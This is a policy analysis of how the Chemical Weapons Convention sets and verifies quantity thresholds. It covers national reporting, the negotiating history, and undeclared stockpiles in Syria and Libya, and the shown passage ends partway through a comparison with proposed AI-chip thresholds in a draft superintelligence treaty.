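
The UK government's *Aggregate national data electronic declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals* (2025) requires figures from all producers, importers and exporters of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, and from all processors and consumers of Schedule 2 chemicals, "regardless of the volumes involved". It exempts mixtures below the agreed percentages. The government attributes this approach to the 2002 decision, although that decision only requires totals above the thresholds.

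The duty covers universities and government laboratories as well as companies. The government serves each one with a legal notice, and it is an offence to fail to reply on time without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information. Filing these figures does not by itself expose an organisation to OPCW inspections, so organisations have one less reason to conceal them.

Each organisation must also name the British companies that supplied it with the chemicals and those it sent them to. If a supplier names a customer that has never filed, officials can ask that customer next. Only the company that directly imports a chemical reports the import, so shipments that traders resell are not counted twice.

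The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that 253 organisations filed figures for the national total in 2025. Only nine filed Schedule 2 plant declarations and none filed for Schedule 3, down from 14 in 1998. Any remaining Schedule 3 production in Britain below 30 tonnes would therefore appear only in the national figures.

The number of organisations filing for the national total fell from 281 in 2004 to 193 in 2010, then rose to 289 by 2012. The rise could mean that more small users had appeared or that officials had become better at finding them, but the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

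American rules require much less of small users. A site files production figures only if one of its plants exceeds the threshold. An importer or exporter reports a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical only if its own yearly imports or exports exceed the threshold for that chemical. BIS says the government adds up the company reports to produce national trade totals and does not pass on individual firms' details.

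If the forty sites making 0.9 tonnes each were in the United States, none would file a production declaration under these rules. The national total would include their 36 tonnes only if the government learned of them some other way. The American approach saves small firms paperwork, and it may miss little production if there are few such firms. But the 2002 decision applies the threshold to the country's total, and officials cannot know whether many small amounts together exceed it unless they ask about them.

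### When importer and exporter disagree

Trade is the only part of the national total that a second government also reports. The OPCW's Secretariat can therefore compare one country's declared exports to another with the other country's declared imports. The standard term for mismatches between the two is "transfer discrepancies", as in the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*.

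The British and American rules could produce a discrepancy between the two countries' trade figures even if nobody made a mistake or lied. Suppose British exporters sell 0.9 tonnes of thiodiglycol to each of forty American importers. Britain counts every sale and reports 36 tonnes of exports to the United States. Each American importer buys less than the 1-tonne threshold, so it has nothing to report. If the American total relied on company reports alone, it would show no imports, and the two countries' figures would differ by 36 tonnes.

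Mixtures have the same effect. A 100-tonne shipment of a 60 per cent triethanolamine solution contains 60 tonnes of the chemical, which is listed in Schedule 3. A British exporter would have to report those 60 tonnes, but an American importer would report nothing because the solution is below the American limit of 80 per cent.

The OPCW lists several other causes. Some national laws don't let officials collect all the data they need, and some traders and customs officers don't know the rules. Clerks make errors or confuse units of weight, and an entry in kilograms instead of tonnes changes a figure a thousandfold. Shipments around New Year are another cause. If 50 tonnes leave one country on 28 December and arrive in another on 9 January, the exporter counts them in the old year and the importer in the new one, so the two countries' figures disagree by 50 tonnes in both years, in opposite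 directions.

Countries have also disagreed about what counts as an import or export. In 2008 members adopted voluntary guidelines that define both as physical movement between countries and exclude goods in transit. Under these guidelines, the importing country names the country that the goods were shipped from, even if they were made elsewhere. If a Belgian trader ships German-made thiodiglycol from Antwerp to Brazil, Brazil should report an import from Belgium.

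Because of the reporting thresholds, one country may have to report a trade that the other does not. If a country imports 20 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from each of two other countries in a year, its total of 40 tonnes is above the 30-tonne threshold, so it must report the imports and name both suppliers. It may enter each amount as less than 30 tonnes. A supplier that exported only those 20 tonnes that year has nothing to report. The Secretariat then sees an import with no matching export, although both governments followed the rules.

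When the Secretariat finds a discrepancy, it writes to both governments and encourages them to check their records and consult each other. In 2004 the Executive Council urged governments to respond within 90 days to questions about their declarations, but it excluded transfer discrepancies from that deadline.

The problem has lasted for most of the Convention's life. OPCW papers were already examining its causes in January 2001, and the handbook calls it "a major issue". In November 2024, how best to resolve discrepancies was still one of the main topics at the annual meeting of National Authorities in The Hague, which drew 200 participants from 128 member states (OPCW, 2025).

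Discrepancies often have innocent explanations, so a discrepancy is weak evidence that anyone has diverted a chemical, and a real diversion could go unnoticed.

Problems with national figures for production, processing and consumption are relatively infrequent, according to the OPCW's handbook. This may be partly because they are harder to detect than errors in trade figures. Two governments report each international shipment, but only one reports what a country's own factories make. If that government misses some small sites, nobody has a second figure to compare with its total.

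## Why did the negotiators choose these quantities?

Governments bargained over the Convention's quantities for years in Geneva. The negotiating papers record fairly well why governments wanted a ceiling and thresholds, but rarely why they chose particular numbers. Western governments wanted thresholds tied to the amounts that would matter in a war. East Germany wanted to calculate them from the chemistry, and the chemical industry feared that low thresholds would bring inspectors into research laboratories. Many of the final figures began as American proposals.

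The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for arms control negotiations. From 1984 its members worked on a "rolling text", a joint draft with unagreed wording in square brackets. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) describes the draft as it stood at the end of 1989. The draft's lists of chemicals drew heavily on a 1985 Swedish proposal, which sorted chemicals into three groups by the risk they posed to the treaty. Work on industry sped up only after 1987, when the Soviet Union and its allies accepted mandatory inspections.

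### Where the tonne came from

The idea of a national ceiling goes back at least to talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in the late 1970s. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1978) reports that American negotiators had presented views on what quantity of toxic chemicals a state should have for protective purposes, and that the Soviet side had agreed in principle to a ceiling on the "super-toxic" ones. A State Department telegram of the same title (1979) reports some further progress on limits, but neither telegram gives a figure.

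In a February 1983 paper on what a ban should contain, the United States (1983) proposed that a state's stock for protective purposes be "as low as possible" and not exceed one metric ton. The proposed limit covered both what a state acquired and what it had on hand, which the Convention now restricts separately. It applied to super-toxic lethal chemicals and their key precursors. The paper defined super-toxic lethal chemicals as those with a median lethal dose of no more than 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, or an equivalent measure for inhalation, so that the category would include nerve agents and mustard gas but not hydrogen cyanide.

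Neither the paper nor Bernauer gives a reason for choosing one tonne. The number may be older than 1983, since the Americans were already discussing quantities in 1978, but none of these documents records how it was derived.

The one-tonne ceiling was probably a round upper bound that nobody had calculated very closely or found worth reopening. In 1983 it covered only protective work. By 1989 it also had to cover research, medicine and pharmaceuticals, yet the figure had not changed. Bernauer lists many open questions about Schedule 1, including whether the reaction vessels at the single small-scale facility should hold 1, 10 or 100 litres, but the one-tonne ceiling is not among them.

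The one-tonne figures in the definition of a weapons production facility have a separate history. The February 1989 draft in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) exempted plants with a yearly capacity below "[1,000-2,000] kilograms". A footnote deferred the choice until delegations had agreed on what capacity meant. The figure for chemicals with little permitted use was still blank, but both figures ended up as 1 tonne.

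### Ten kilograms and a hundred grams

In its 1983 paper, the United States proposed confining production for protective purposes to a single facility. Negotiators found it harder to agree on whether anyone else could make Schedule 1 chemicals. The United States wanted to allow laboratory quantities elsewhere, arguing that a complete ban would interfere with civilian industry, especially drug companies. Sweden was willing to consider extremely small amounts, while the Soviet Union and its allies were opposed.

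Their position began to shift in 1987 and 1988 over nitrogen mustard, which doctors used to treat cancer. Once they accepted that hospitals and drug companies might need this one Schedule 1 chemical from outside the single facility, the discussion moved on to small amounts of other Schedule 1 chemicals. American and Soviet negotiators worked out the main points between themselves, including the 10 kg and 100 g tiers, and the other delegations added them to the rolling text in 1989.

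The United States had proposed the 10 kg limit. Bernauer records no calculation behind either that limit or the 100 g figure. The latter had appeared in the 1983 American paper, but as a limit on how much super-toxic chemical a state could transfer in any 12 months.

Governments still disagreed about the smallest laboratories. In Western countries, much of the relevant research took place in companies and universities, so the United States saw no need for state approval or international checks. In socialist and many non-aligned countries, the state already controlled such research. Checking laboratories this small would also have meant looking for the development of chemical weapons rather than their production, and many governments doubted that this was feasible.

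Protective work caused more concern. Proposals ranged from one to 20 small laboratories per country, and the Soviet Union would accept one if the government approved it and declared its name and location. The adopted compromise exempts the smallest medical and research laboratories, as the Americans wished, but allows only one extra facility for protective work, which the state must declare, as the Soviet Union had wanted. The negotiators did not adopt an American proposal to limit "ultra-toxic" chemicals to 10 g a year.

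### How much would matter in a war?

For Schedule 2 chemicals, negotiators argued mainly over what a threshold should measure. Several delegations, particularly Western ones, wanted thresholds to correspond to militarily significant quantities. In their view, a treaty protects its members if it assures them that nobody is secretly acquiring enough to affect a war. They thought inspectors should not spend time looking for a few grams of nerve agent in a small laboratory, because that amount could not threaten a state.

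The United States proposed a scale for each facility:

- up to 1 tonne a year, no declaration;
- from 1 to 10 tonnes, a yearly declaration;
- above 10 tonnes, detailed reports and at least one inspection a year;
- above 100 tonnes, more intrusive checks, because diverting that much could give a state a militarily significant capability.

The declaration threshold on this scale is a hundredth of the quantity that the Americans called significant. Several plants below the threshold would therefore still fall short of that quantity together, though enough of them would reach it. Bernauer notes that plants can each be below the level of military relevance but exceed it in total.

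East Germany objected that nobody had agreed on what a militarily significant quantity was. The amount would depend on the chemical, the aim of the operation and the theatre of war. In a separate proposal on "security stocks", France had used the amount an army would need to sustain chemical retaliation in one theatre for three days. That came to about 4,000 tonnes for the United States or the Soviet Union and 1,000 tonnes for other countries. Japan wanted a different minimum for each chemical.

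The East German alternative started from 1 tonne of the most effective Schedule 1 chemical. Officials would work out how much of each other agent would have the same effect, and how much precursor that amount required. Making 1 tonne of mustard gas takes about 770 kg of thiodiglycol if none is wasted. If the reference agent were ten times as effective as mustard gas, the equivalent would be 10 tonnes of mustard gas, and the threshold for thiodiglycol would be about 7.7 tonnes. Every precursor would have its own threshold, and governments would have had to agree on how effective each agent was. That depends on some of the same battlefield conditions that East Germany had cited against the Western approach.

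Neither method settled the quantities. By the end of 1989, according to Bernauer, delegations recognised that they would also have to rely on practical considerations and experience. Lowering a threshold meant more sites to inspect, higher costs and a greater risk that companies would lose trade secrets. Governments were exchanging data on how much of each chemical their industries made, partly to see how many plants a given threshold would cover.

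| Quantity | Proposals in the late 1980s | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of most Schedule 2 precursors | 10 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | 1 tonne |
| Routine inspection of most Schedule 2 precursors | 10 tonnes (American proposal) | 10 tonnes |
| Declaration of Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes (American proposal); 5 or 50 tonnes for precursors and 50 or 500 tonnes for agents such as phosgene | 30 tonnes |
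| Routine inspection of Schedule 3 plants | None planned in the 1989 draft | 200 tonnes |

The much lower figures for BZ result from a compromise over which schedule to list it on. In 1989 it was on Schedule 1. The committee chairman's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (Conference on Disarmament, 1992), on the June 1992 draft, places it on Schedule 2 and attributes the low thresholds to the particular risk it posed.

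Schedule 3 inspections were a late addition. In 1989 they had seemed impractical because the world produced so much of these chemicals. The chairman's draft included them but set the inspection threshold near the high end of the figures under discussion, and it exempted companies that only consumed the chemicals. He wrote that this part reflected the essence of a paper by twelve delegations. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists them as Algeria, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Mexico, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Zaire. The 200-tonne figure therefore looks more like a concession made to reach agreement than an estimate of military risk.

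### One tonne beside a stockpile

Military need is a more useful standard for judging the one-tonne ceiling, even if nobody used it to set the figure. One tonne is a thousandth of what France thought an ordinary army would need for three days, and one four-thousandth of the figure for a superpower.

Actual stockpiles were larger still. Scientific American (1980) described containers at a single depot in Tooele, Utah, that held about a million gallons of sarin, which is roughly 4,100 tonnes at sarin's density. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. If each of the Convention's 193 members held one tonne for permitted purposes, the total would be less than 0.3 per cent of the roughly 70,494 tonnes of weapons that members declared in the most dangerous category.

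A state that respects the ceiling therefore cannot keep a reserve for sustained chemical warfare under the name of defensive research.

But a tonne still contains a great many lethal doses. At the limit of the 1983 American definition, the median lethal dose for a 70 kg person is 35 mg, so a tonne holds more than 28 million doses. This doesn't predict casualties, because any weapon would deliver at most a tiny fraction of them to people. Even so, East Germany's objection mattered, because with so many doses in a tonne, an amount too small for a campaign could be more than enough to attack one town or airfield.

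The ceiling also lets a state keep chemists who know how to make these agents and a place where they can lawfully practise. It does not limit the Schedule 2 and 3 precursors from which a state could make far more than a tonne of agent if it decided to break the treaty.

### Trials in multi-purpose plants

Governments tested inspection procedures on their own chemical industries before they finished the treaty. After a Soviet proposal in February 1988, they agreed on guidelines and ran these national trial inspections. Bernauer lists reports from 18 governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil and both German states. Most of the trials took place at plants that made or used Schedule 2 chemicals.

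Multi-purpose plants were especially hard to inspect. They use the same vessels and pipes for one product after another, so a line that makes a pesticide ingredient one month may make something else the next. Inspectors had trouble deciding which part of such a site was the facility they were supposed to inspect. The model agreements meant to set out in advance what inspectors could see needed changes for the same reason. The trials also indicated that checking a plant's records could reduce the need for samples, and that the instruments for on-site work were not fully developed.

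Because these were national exercises, they tested procedures better than detection. A government inspecting a cooperative company in its own country learns how long a visit takes and which documents to ask for, but less about whether foreign inspectors would catch a government that was hiding something.

Multi-purpose plants also made it difficult to base thresholds on capacity. Delegations worried about factories that could make far more of a precursor than their customers needed, and about idle ones that could start quickly. The delegations spent years trying to define production capacity. Technical experts proposed measuring how much of a specific substance a plant could make in a year with the process it used or planned to use. That suits a plant built for one product, but a multi-purpose plant has a different capacity for each product and process.

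For the single small-scale facility, the negotiators avoided the problem by limiting the volume of its vessels. For Schedule 2 plants, they used actual production as evidence of what a plant could do. As a result, a factory that could make 500 tonnes of a precursor but makes none does not have to declare that capacity.

### Sites that nobody had declared

By 1989 several delegations had noticed a larger gap in routine inspections, which would miss hidden workshops and undeclared units inside declared factories. Challenge inspections could reach both, but requesting one amounts to an accusation, and governments feared that others would abuse them for political purposes.

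In 1988 West Germany proposed "ad hoc checks". Each government would give the future inspectorate a national register of chemical plants above a certain production capacity, whether or not they handled listed chemicals. The inspectorate would choose plants from the register at random and arrive at short notice. Its inspectors would take samples, analyse them on the spot with portable instruments and look only for listed chemicals that the plant should have declared. If they found none, they would leave within hours.

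West Germany tested this proposal in June 1989 and reported that a few hours were enough to show, with a high degree of certainty, that a plant was not engaged in forbidden activity. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because West Germany was testing its own proposal on its own industry.

Critics pointed out that random selection might send inspectors to thousands of irrelevant plants. Some doubted that the inspectorate would still seem impartial if it could start inspections on its own initiative. The proposal also left part of the original gap open, since a plant missing from the register could never be selected.

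In 1989, Britain proposed letting governments choose which sites to inspect. Any member could send the inspectorate to any facility in another member's territory, civilian or military, without alleging a violation. Quotas would limit how many of these "ad hoc inspections" a country had to accept, how many it could request, or both. Inspectors could concentrate on the sites that most worried other governments, including sites not on any register. To critics, the scheme seemed like challenge inspection with a quota and some elements of routine inspection, and Britain had given few details of how the visits would differ.

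The German and British proposals would have treated an undeclared workshop differently. If its owner ran a registered plant, the German proposal might have led inspectors to the site by chance. If the workshop was in an unregistered warehouse, only the British proposal could have reached it, and only if another government already had a reason to pick that address.

The final text contains something close to the German register. Sites that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals must declare, and the inspectorate selects some of them for visits. The chairman had to find a compromise between governments that wanted "broad and shallow" coverage of industry and others that wanted nothing beyond Schedule 3. According to the Conference on Disarmament, his draft combined a broad duty to declare with a high threshold and limited access for inspectors, and delayed inspections until the fourth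 year after the treaty entered into force. An important difference from the German plan is that the Convention counts what plants produced in the previous year, whereas West Germany would have registered them by capacity. An idle plant can therefore drop off the Convention's list.

Less of the British proposal remains. The chairman's draft left open whether governments could suggest which of these plants to inspect. The Convention caps the number of industry inspections that a country must accept each year, a kind of quota that both proposals had mentioned. Quotas for challenge inspections did not win enough support. Supporters saw them as protection against too many requests, but opponents feared that a fixed allowance would make an exceptional measure normal.

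The Convention relies on challenge inspections for undeclared sites and gives no member the right to send inspectors to them routinely. The chairman called challenge inspections the "ultimate safety net" for concerns about industry that routine checks had not resolved.

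## What does the Convention's record show about undeclared quantities?

The negotiators expected routine inspections to confirm what governments declared and challenge inspections to deal with what they hid. Since 1997 the OPCW has built up a large record of declared industry. Two member states, Libya and Syria, hid chemical weapons from the OPCW, and inspectors saw them only after rebels had overthrown those governments. No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in either country or anywhere else.

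### What inspectors find at declared sites

At the end of 2024, 80 member states had declared 5,502 industrial sites and facilities, according to the OPCW. The last column below shows how long inspectors would take to visit every eligible site once at the 2024 pace of inspections.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Time to visit all once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
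| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The inspection threshold makes the most difference for Schedule 2, where it exempts half of the declared sites. Nearly all declared sites in the last two rows are open to inspection, but few are inspected in any given year.

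The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and had risen to 200 by 2024.

Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in those 200 inspections, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases they recommended that the government add information to its declaration. Inspectors mostly look at plants and records. They took samples for analysis at only six sites in 2024 and at none in 2021 or 2022.

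In 2024, errors in declarations led to three visits to plants that were not subject to inspection. Inspectors can catch such errors because the plants are on their list. They are much less likely to notice a plant that was wrongly left off, so 200 satisfactory visits are very weak evidence about how many plants are missing.

### Late and missing declarations

About a quarter of the governments that report on the previous year do so late. In 2024, 102 states submitted declarations for 2023, and 76 met the deadline. The 102 apparently include 14 that reported having nothing to declare. Of the 88 that declared facilities or activities, 68 (77 per cent) were on time, according to the OPCW. The share for 2022 was 80 per cent (OPCW 2024). The OPCW (2025) gives 83 per cent for 2024, but that figure counts a state as on time if it sent at least part of its declaration by the deadline, and excludes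 states that filed after May 2025.

Late filing delays the inspectors' work, but at least they know that the government has something to report. By the end of 2024, 91 of the 193 members had sent no declaration for 2023. Many of them probably had no activity above the thresholds, but inspectors can't tell from a missing declaration alone whether a country has no chemical industry or its officials have overlooked a factory.

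Trade figures help a little in revealing undeclared quantities. The declarations for 2023 show 124 states involved in trade in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 states filed, so at least 22 appear only because a trading partner named them. Some of these presumably traded too little to owe a report. A missing declaration is also hard to notice, because 567 of the 807 transfers above the threshold showed discrepancies.

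### What "100 per cent destroyed" leaves out

The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The OPCW could then report that its members had eliminated 100 per cent of the agents they had declared in the most dangerous category. That figure is accurate, but it is a percentage of what members declared, so hidden weapons would not lower it.

A state can leave weapons undeclared without cheating, because armies buried or abandoned huge numbers of chemical shells in the first half of the twentieth century, often without usable records. People still dig them up. By the end of 2024, 19 states had declared 157,445 chemical weapons made before 1946 and had destroyed about 78 per cent of them. The treaty has a separate category for munitions that one state left on another's territory. China had declared 153,677 of these, and Japan, which abandoned them there, had declared 153,665.

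The two governments' counts differ by only 12 items, much closer than members' figures on trade in chemicals usually are. But the governments cooperate on excavating and destroying the weapons, so their counts are not independent, and both could be missing the same buried shells.

### Syria's declaration

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria joined the Convention later that year, under threat of American air strikes. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

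Measured against the declaration, the programme was gone. But the declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW began to document this almost at once. In 2014 it set up a Declaration Assessment Team to question Syrian officials about gaps and contradictions, and by the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues. In response, the Assad government amended its declaration 20 times. It added:

- one production facility;
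- four research and development facilities;
- activities involving six chemical warfare agents;
- a substantial amount of munitions.

The amendments followed the team's questions, so they look more like admissions of what the government could no longer deny than corrections of its own mistakes. Only seven of the 26 issues were resolved. According to the OPCW, the other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that might be undeclared or that nobody had verified.

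Further evidence came in 2020, when OPCW investigators blamed Syrian government forces for using sarin in the northern town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the declared stockpile had left the country. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that the government must either have kept some sarin back or have started making it again. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had, the facilities behind the attacks and everything missing from its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties suspended several of its rights as a member.

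The OPCW also had a special mandate to inspect two sites of Syria's military research centre, at Barzah and Jamrayah. In November 2018 inspectors detected a chemical from Schedule 2, Part B, at Barzah. A civilian plant below the 1-tonne threshold would not have had to declare it, but in November 2024 inspectors were still asking why it was there, because even a small amount needed an explanation.

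### What turned up after Assad

Assad fled in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites the following March. By July the OPCW (2025) had "no doubt" that the previous authorities had continuously tried to mislead its inspectors. The UN's *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* describes signs of nerve agents in samples from one site.

The largest find came in May 2026. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that a team visiting undeclared locations in northern coastal and central Syria found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. It also found separate chemicals, related equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The UN reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, its disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the bombs were of the type used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah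 and Khan Shaykhun. The rockets matched those fired at Ghouta.

Inspectors had spent 12 years establishing that the declaration was wrong, but they could not find these weapons until Syria had a government that wanted them found. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the new authorities had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Russia's delegate objected to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame for the find and said the organisation had compromised itself long ago. But Syria's representative called the find a "decisive turning point", and his government had no obvious reason to invent a stockpile that it would have to guard and destroy.

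Syria has started destroying its chemical weapons, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*. Syria had regained its vote at the OPCW by July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs. In November, the Syrian government announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, as Shatta (2026) reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

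Nobody yet knows how much is left. Besides 26 declared locations, the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 places and judged that at least four of them could be declarable. If that proportion held across 100 suspected locations, about 20 could be declarable.

That estimate could be too high, because inspectors probably went to the most promising places first. But Syria had already declared at least four of the places they visited, so the share among the suspected sites may be higher than one in five. France's delegate to the Security Council said that the discovery was "only just beginning to reveal the extent of the programme".

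Inspectors learned of 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but the cylinders were gone when they visited in January 2026. The Syrian army opened an investigation. According to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), the cylinders had been removed and reportedly destroyed at a scrap yard. If that is true, they are no longer a danger, but inspectors may never be able to confirm what they held. Inspectors know exactly how many cylinders are missing, but they cannot tell from the number alone whether the gap matters.

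### Would a lower threshold have caught Syria?

Syria's breach did not involve any of the Convention's ceilings or thresholds. The one-tonne ceiling doesn't apply to weapons, and Syria was not trying to keep its military programme below the plant thresholds. Lower thresholds would only have required more paperwork from a government that was already falsifying its declaration.

The lack of a tolerance mattered in Syria. If the Convention had let inspectors close a case once they had accounted for 99 per cent of a declared stockpile, the Syrian government could have argued that any discrepancy below 1 per cent, or about 13 tonnes, was acceptable. With no such allowance, the OPCW kept the case open and told its members every month that the declaration was not accurate and complete.

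When the OPCW issued its 152nd monthly report on Syria in May 2026, 19 of the original 26 issues were still open. The drawback of this persistence is that inspectors may never finish if the rule allows no tolerance, particularly where records have burned or the people who kept them have fled. Members then have to decide politically when an explanation is good enough.

### Libya's second declaration

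Libya had hidden weapons in a similar way a decade earlier. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Convention in 2004, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, a large quantity of precursors and more than 3,500 unfilled aerial bombs. It soon destroyed the bombs under OPCW supervision, and had destroyed about half of the mustard gas by February 2011, when a breakdown at the disposal plant and then the civil war stopped the work.

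After rebels overthrew Gaddafi later that year, the new authorities told the OPCW they had found more chemical weapons. They declared several hundred munitions filled with mustard gas and a few hundred kilograms more in containers, and inspectors confirmed the find in early 2012. By then Libya had been a member for eight years and had received inspectors for much of that time.

The loose mustard gas in the containers weighed less than the one-tonne ceiling, but that was no defence, because Libya had kept the gas as part of a weapons stockpile.

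Gaddafi may have hidden these munitions as a reserve, or his officials may have lost track of them. There were few of them compared with the declared stock, which fits either explanation. Either way, the original declaration was wrong, and the inspectors, who were busy verifying the declared weapons, did not find out.

Eight states have declared chemical weapons stockpiles to the OPCW. Libya and Syria are the only two in which rebels later overthrew the government that had made the declaration, and both declarations proved incomplete. The lack of similar finds in the other six states is weaker evidence that their declarations were complete than it seems, because no new government there has opened its predecessor's bunkers and files. But two dictatorships are a poor guide to the other six states, so these cases don't suggest that those states are hiding anything.

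The known cases therefore show the minimum that members have hidden, but not the maximum. A well-hidden stock would not appear in OPCW statistics, whether the government still has it or later destroyed it in secret.

### What did a private group do with a few kilograms?

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leaders expected an apocalyptic war and tried to arm for it. In June 1994 its members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 they released it on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. At the time, Japan had signed the Convention but not ratified it, and the Convention did not enter into force until 1997.

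Aum Shinrikyo planned to make sarin on a military scale. It built a plant at its compound near Mount Fuji to produce about 70 tonnes, but the plant never worked properly. Members instead made much smaller batches, the largest perhaps 30 kg. The Tokyo attack used only several kilograms of impure agent.

Those amounts would have been far too small to concern the Western negotiators who wanted thresholds based on what would matter in a war. They are also small compared with the Convention's ordinary limits, which allow a licensed research facility to make up to 10 kg of Schedule 1 chemicals a year. Had the treaty been in force, Aum's sarin would have been illegal at any weight because of its purpose, but it would not have changed any national total enough for anybody to notice.

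If Aum's planned plant had worked, its output would have been 70 times the national ceiling, and it would have needed precursors in amounts well above the thresholds at which civilian plants must declare. Of the three cases, only this one might have been affected by a plant threshold, though probably not through Aum's own reports. The group bought its supplies through companies it controlled, and those companies would have been very unlikely to file honest declarations.

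If the suppliers had reported their customers, as British firms must, officials could have noticed a large buyer that never filed anything itself. They would still have had to ask what the buyer was doing, and a front company could have prepared an answer.

The first clues came from the area around the compound, where residents complained of foul smells in the summer of 1994 and police found sarin residue in the soil. After a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995, the group dismantled equipment and destroyed most of its stock. Police raided the compound only after the subway attack, in which the group used sarin it had hurriedly made a day or two before.

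Japan ratified the Convention that September. Members must also outlaw chemical weapons in their own criminal law, which gives police a reason to investigate a private group without waiting for inspectors from The Hague.

### Challenge inspections, never used

The challenge inspection, the Convention's remedy for hidden sites, has never been tested in a real dispute. The OPCW recorded no requests for one in 2024, and none is publicly known from any other year since 1997. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the treaty but has not requested an inspection of either.

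Governments have given no agreed reason for not requesting challenge inspections, but several are plausible. The accused state may respond with a request of its own. The evidence the requesting government must supply could expose a spy or an intercepted message. That government must also name the place to be inspected. If the weapons have moved, or the accused state cleans up before inspectors enter, the team may find nothing and the accused state will claim that it has been cleared.

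That last risk is serious because the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the team reaches its border to grant access to the site. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime, so removing a production line would be difficult, but getting rid of a few kilograms of agent inside the building would be easier.

Members have used less confrontational procedures instead. In 2021, after doctors treated the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny for nerve agent poisoning, 45 member states sent Russia written questions under the Convention's rules on consultation. Russia denied responsibility and replied with its own questions. In 2024 Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical help after an incident near the front line. A team collected documents and testimony and took custody of a grenade shell and two soil samples, in which laboratories found the tear gas CS. Such a visit needs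 only the requesting state's consent, so the OPCW can identify the chemical without access to the suspected state's territory.

For Syria, members created special powers that made a challenge inspection largely unnecessary. In September 2013, the Executive Council allowed inspectors to visit any site that another member linked to the weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted. A later decision gave inspectors "full and unfettered access to all buildings" at the two research centre sites, twice a year.

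These powers went further than the Convention's ordinary rules, but inspectors still did not find the bombs and rockets while Assad was in power. Inspectors cannot use a right of access to a hidden depot until they learn where it is. Throughout 2024, the Assad government also denied access to the OPCW team trying to identify who had carried out the attacks.

Work of this kind now takes up a good deal of the inspectors' time. In 2024, non-routine missions took 820 inspector-days, compared with 2,223 for all 200 industry inspections. The OPCW also still trains its staff for challenge inspections, where they practise negotiating access, taking samples and interviewing witnesses.

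The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some governments from cheating, but the record would not show those cases. Any such deterrence has probably weakened, because a government considering hiding weapons today can see that members did not request a challenge inspection even when they were openly accusing another state of using nerve agents.

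## What thresholds have been proposed for AI chips, and what can be detected?

Published site thresholds for AI chips range from 16 to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the lowest threshold, a company would have to declare a room with three ordinary AI servers. A low threshold leaves less computing undeclared, but inspectors must then find very small sites. So far, outsiders can detect a site with any confidence only if it has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

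### A draft treaty that starts at 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) sets out a full treaty text. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

The draft's site threshold covers any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Such a group must be in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition's technical body, where inspectors can monitor it. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the owner has networked them to work together. Ten H100s in one city and ten in another, working on the same job, would count as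 a group of 20.

A standard server holds eight H100s, so two servers hold exactly 16. The draft covers groups above 16 and lets groups below 16 stay undeclared, but it doesn't clearly cover a group of exactly 16. The Convention has a similar small gap at 100 g.

The draft also requires developers to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. For models that existed before the agreement, the ban on further training starts at 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them.

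The site threshold fits these training limits. The authors assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at twice its 16-bit speed, and chips running at half their peak. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second:

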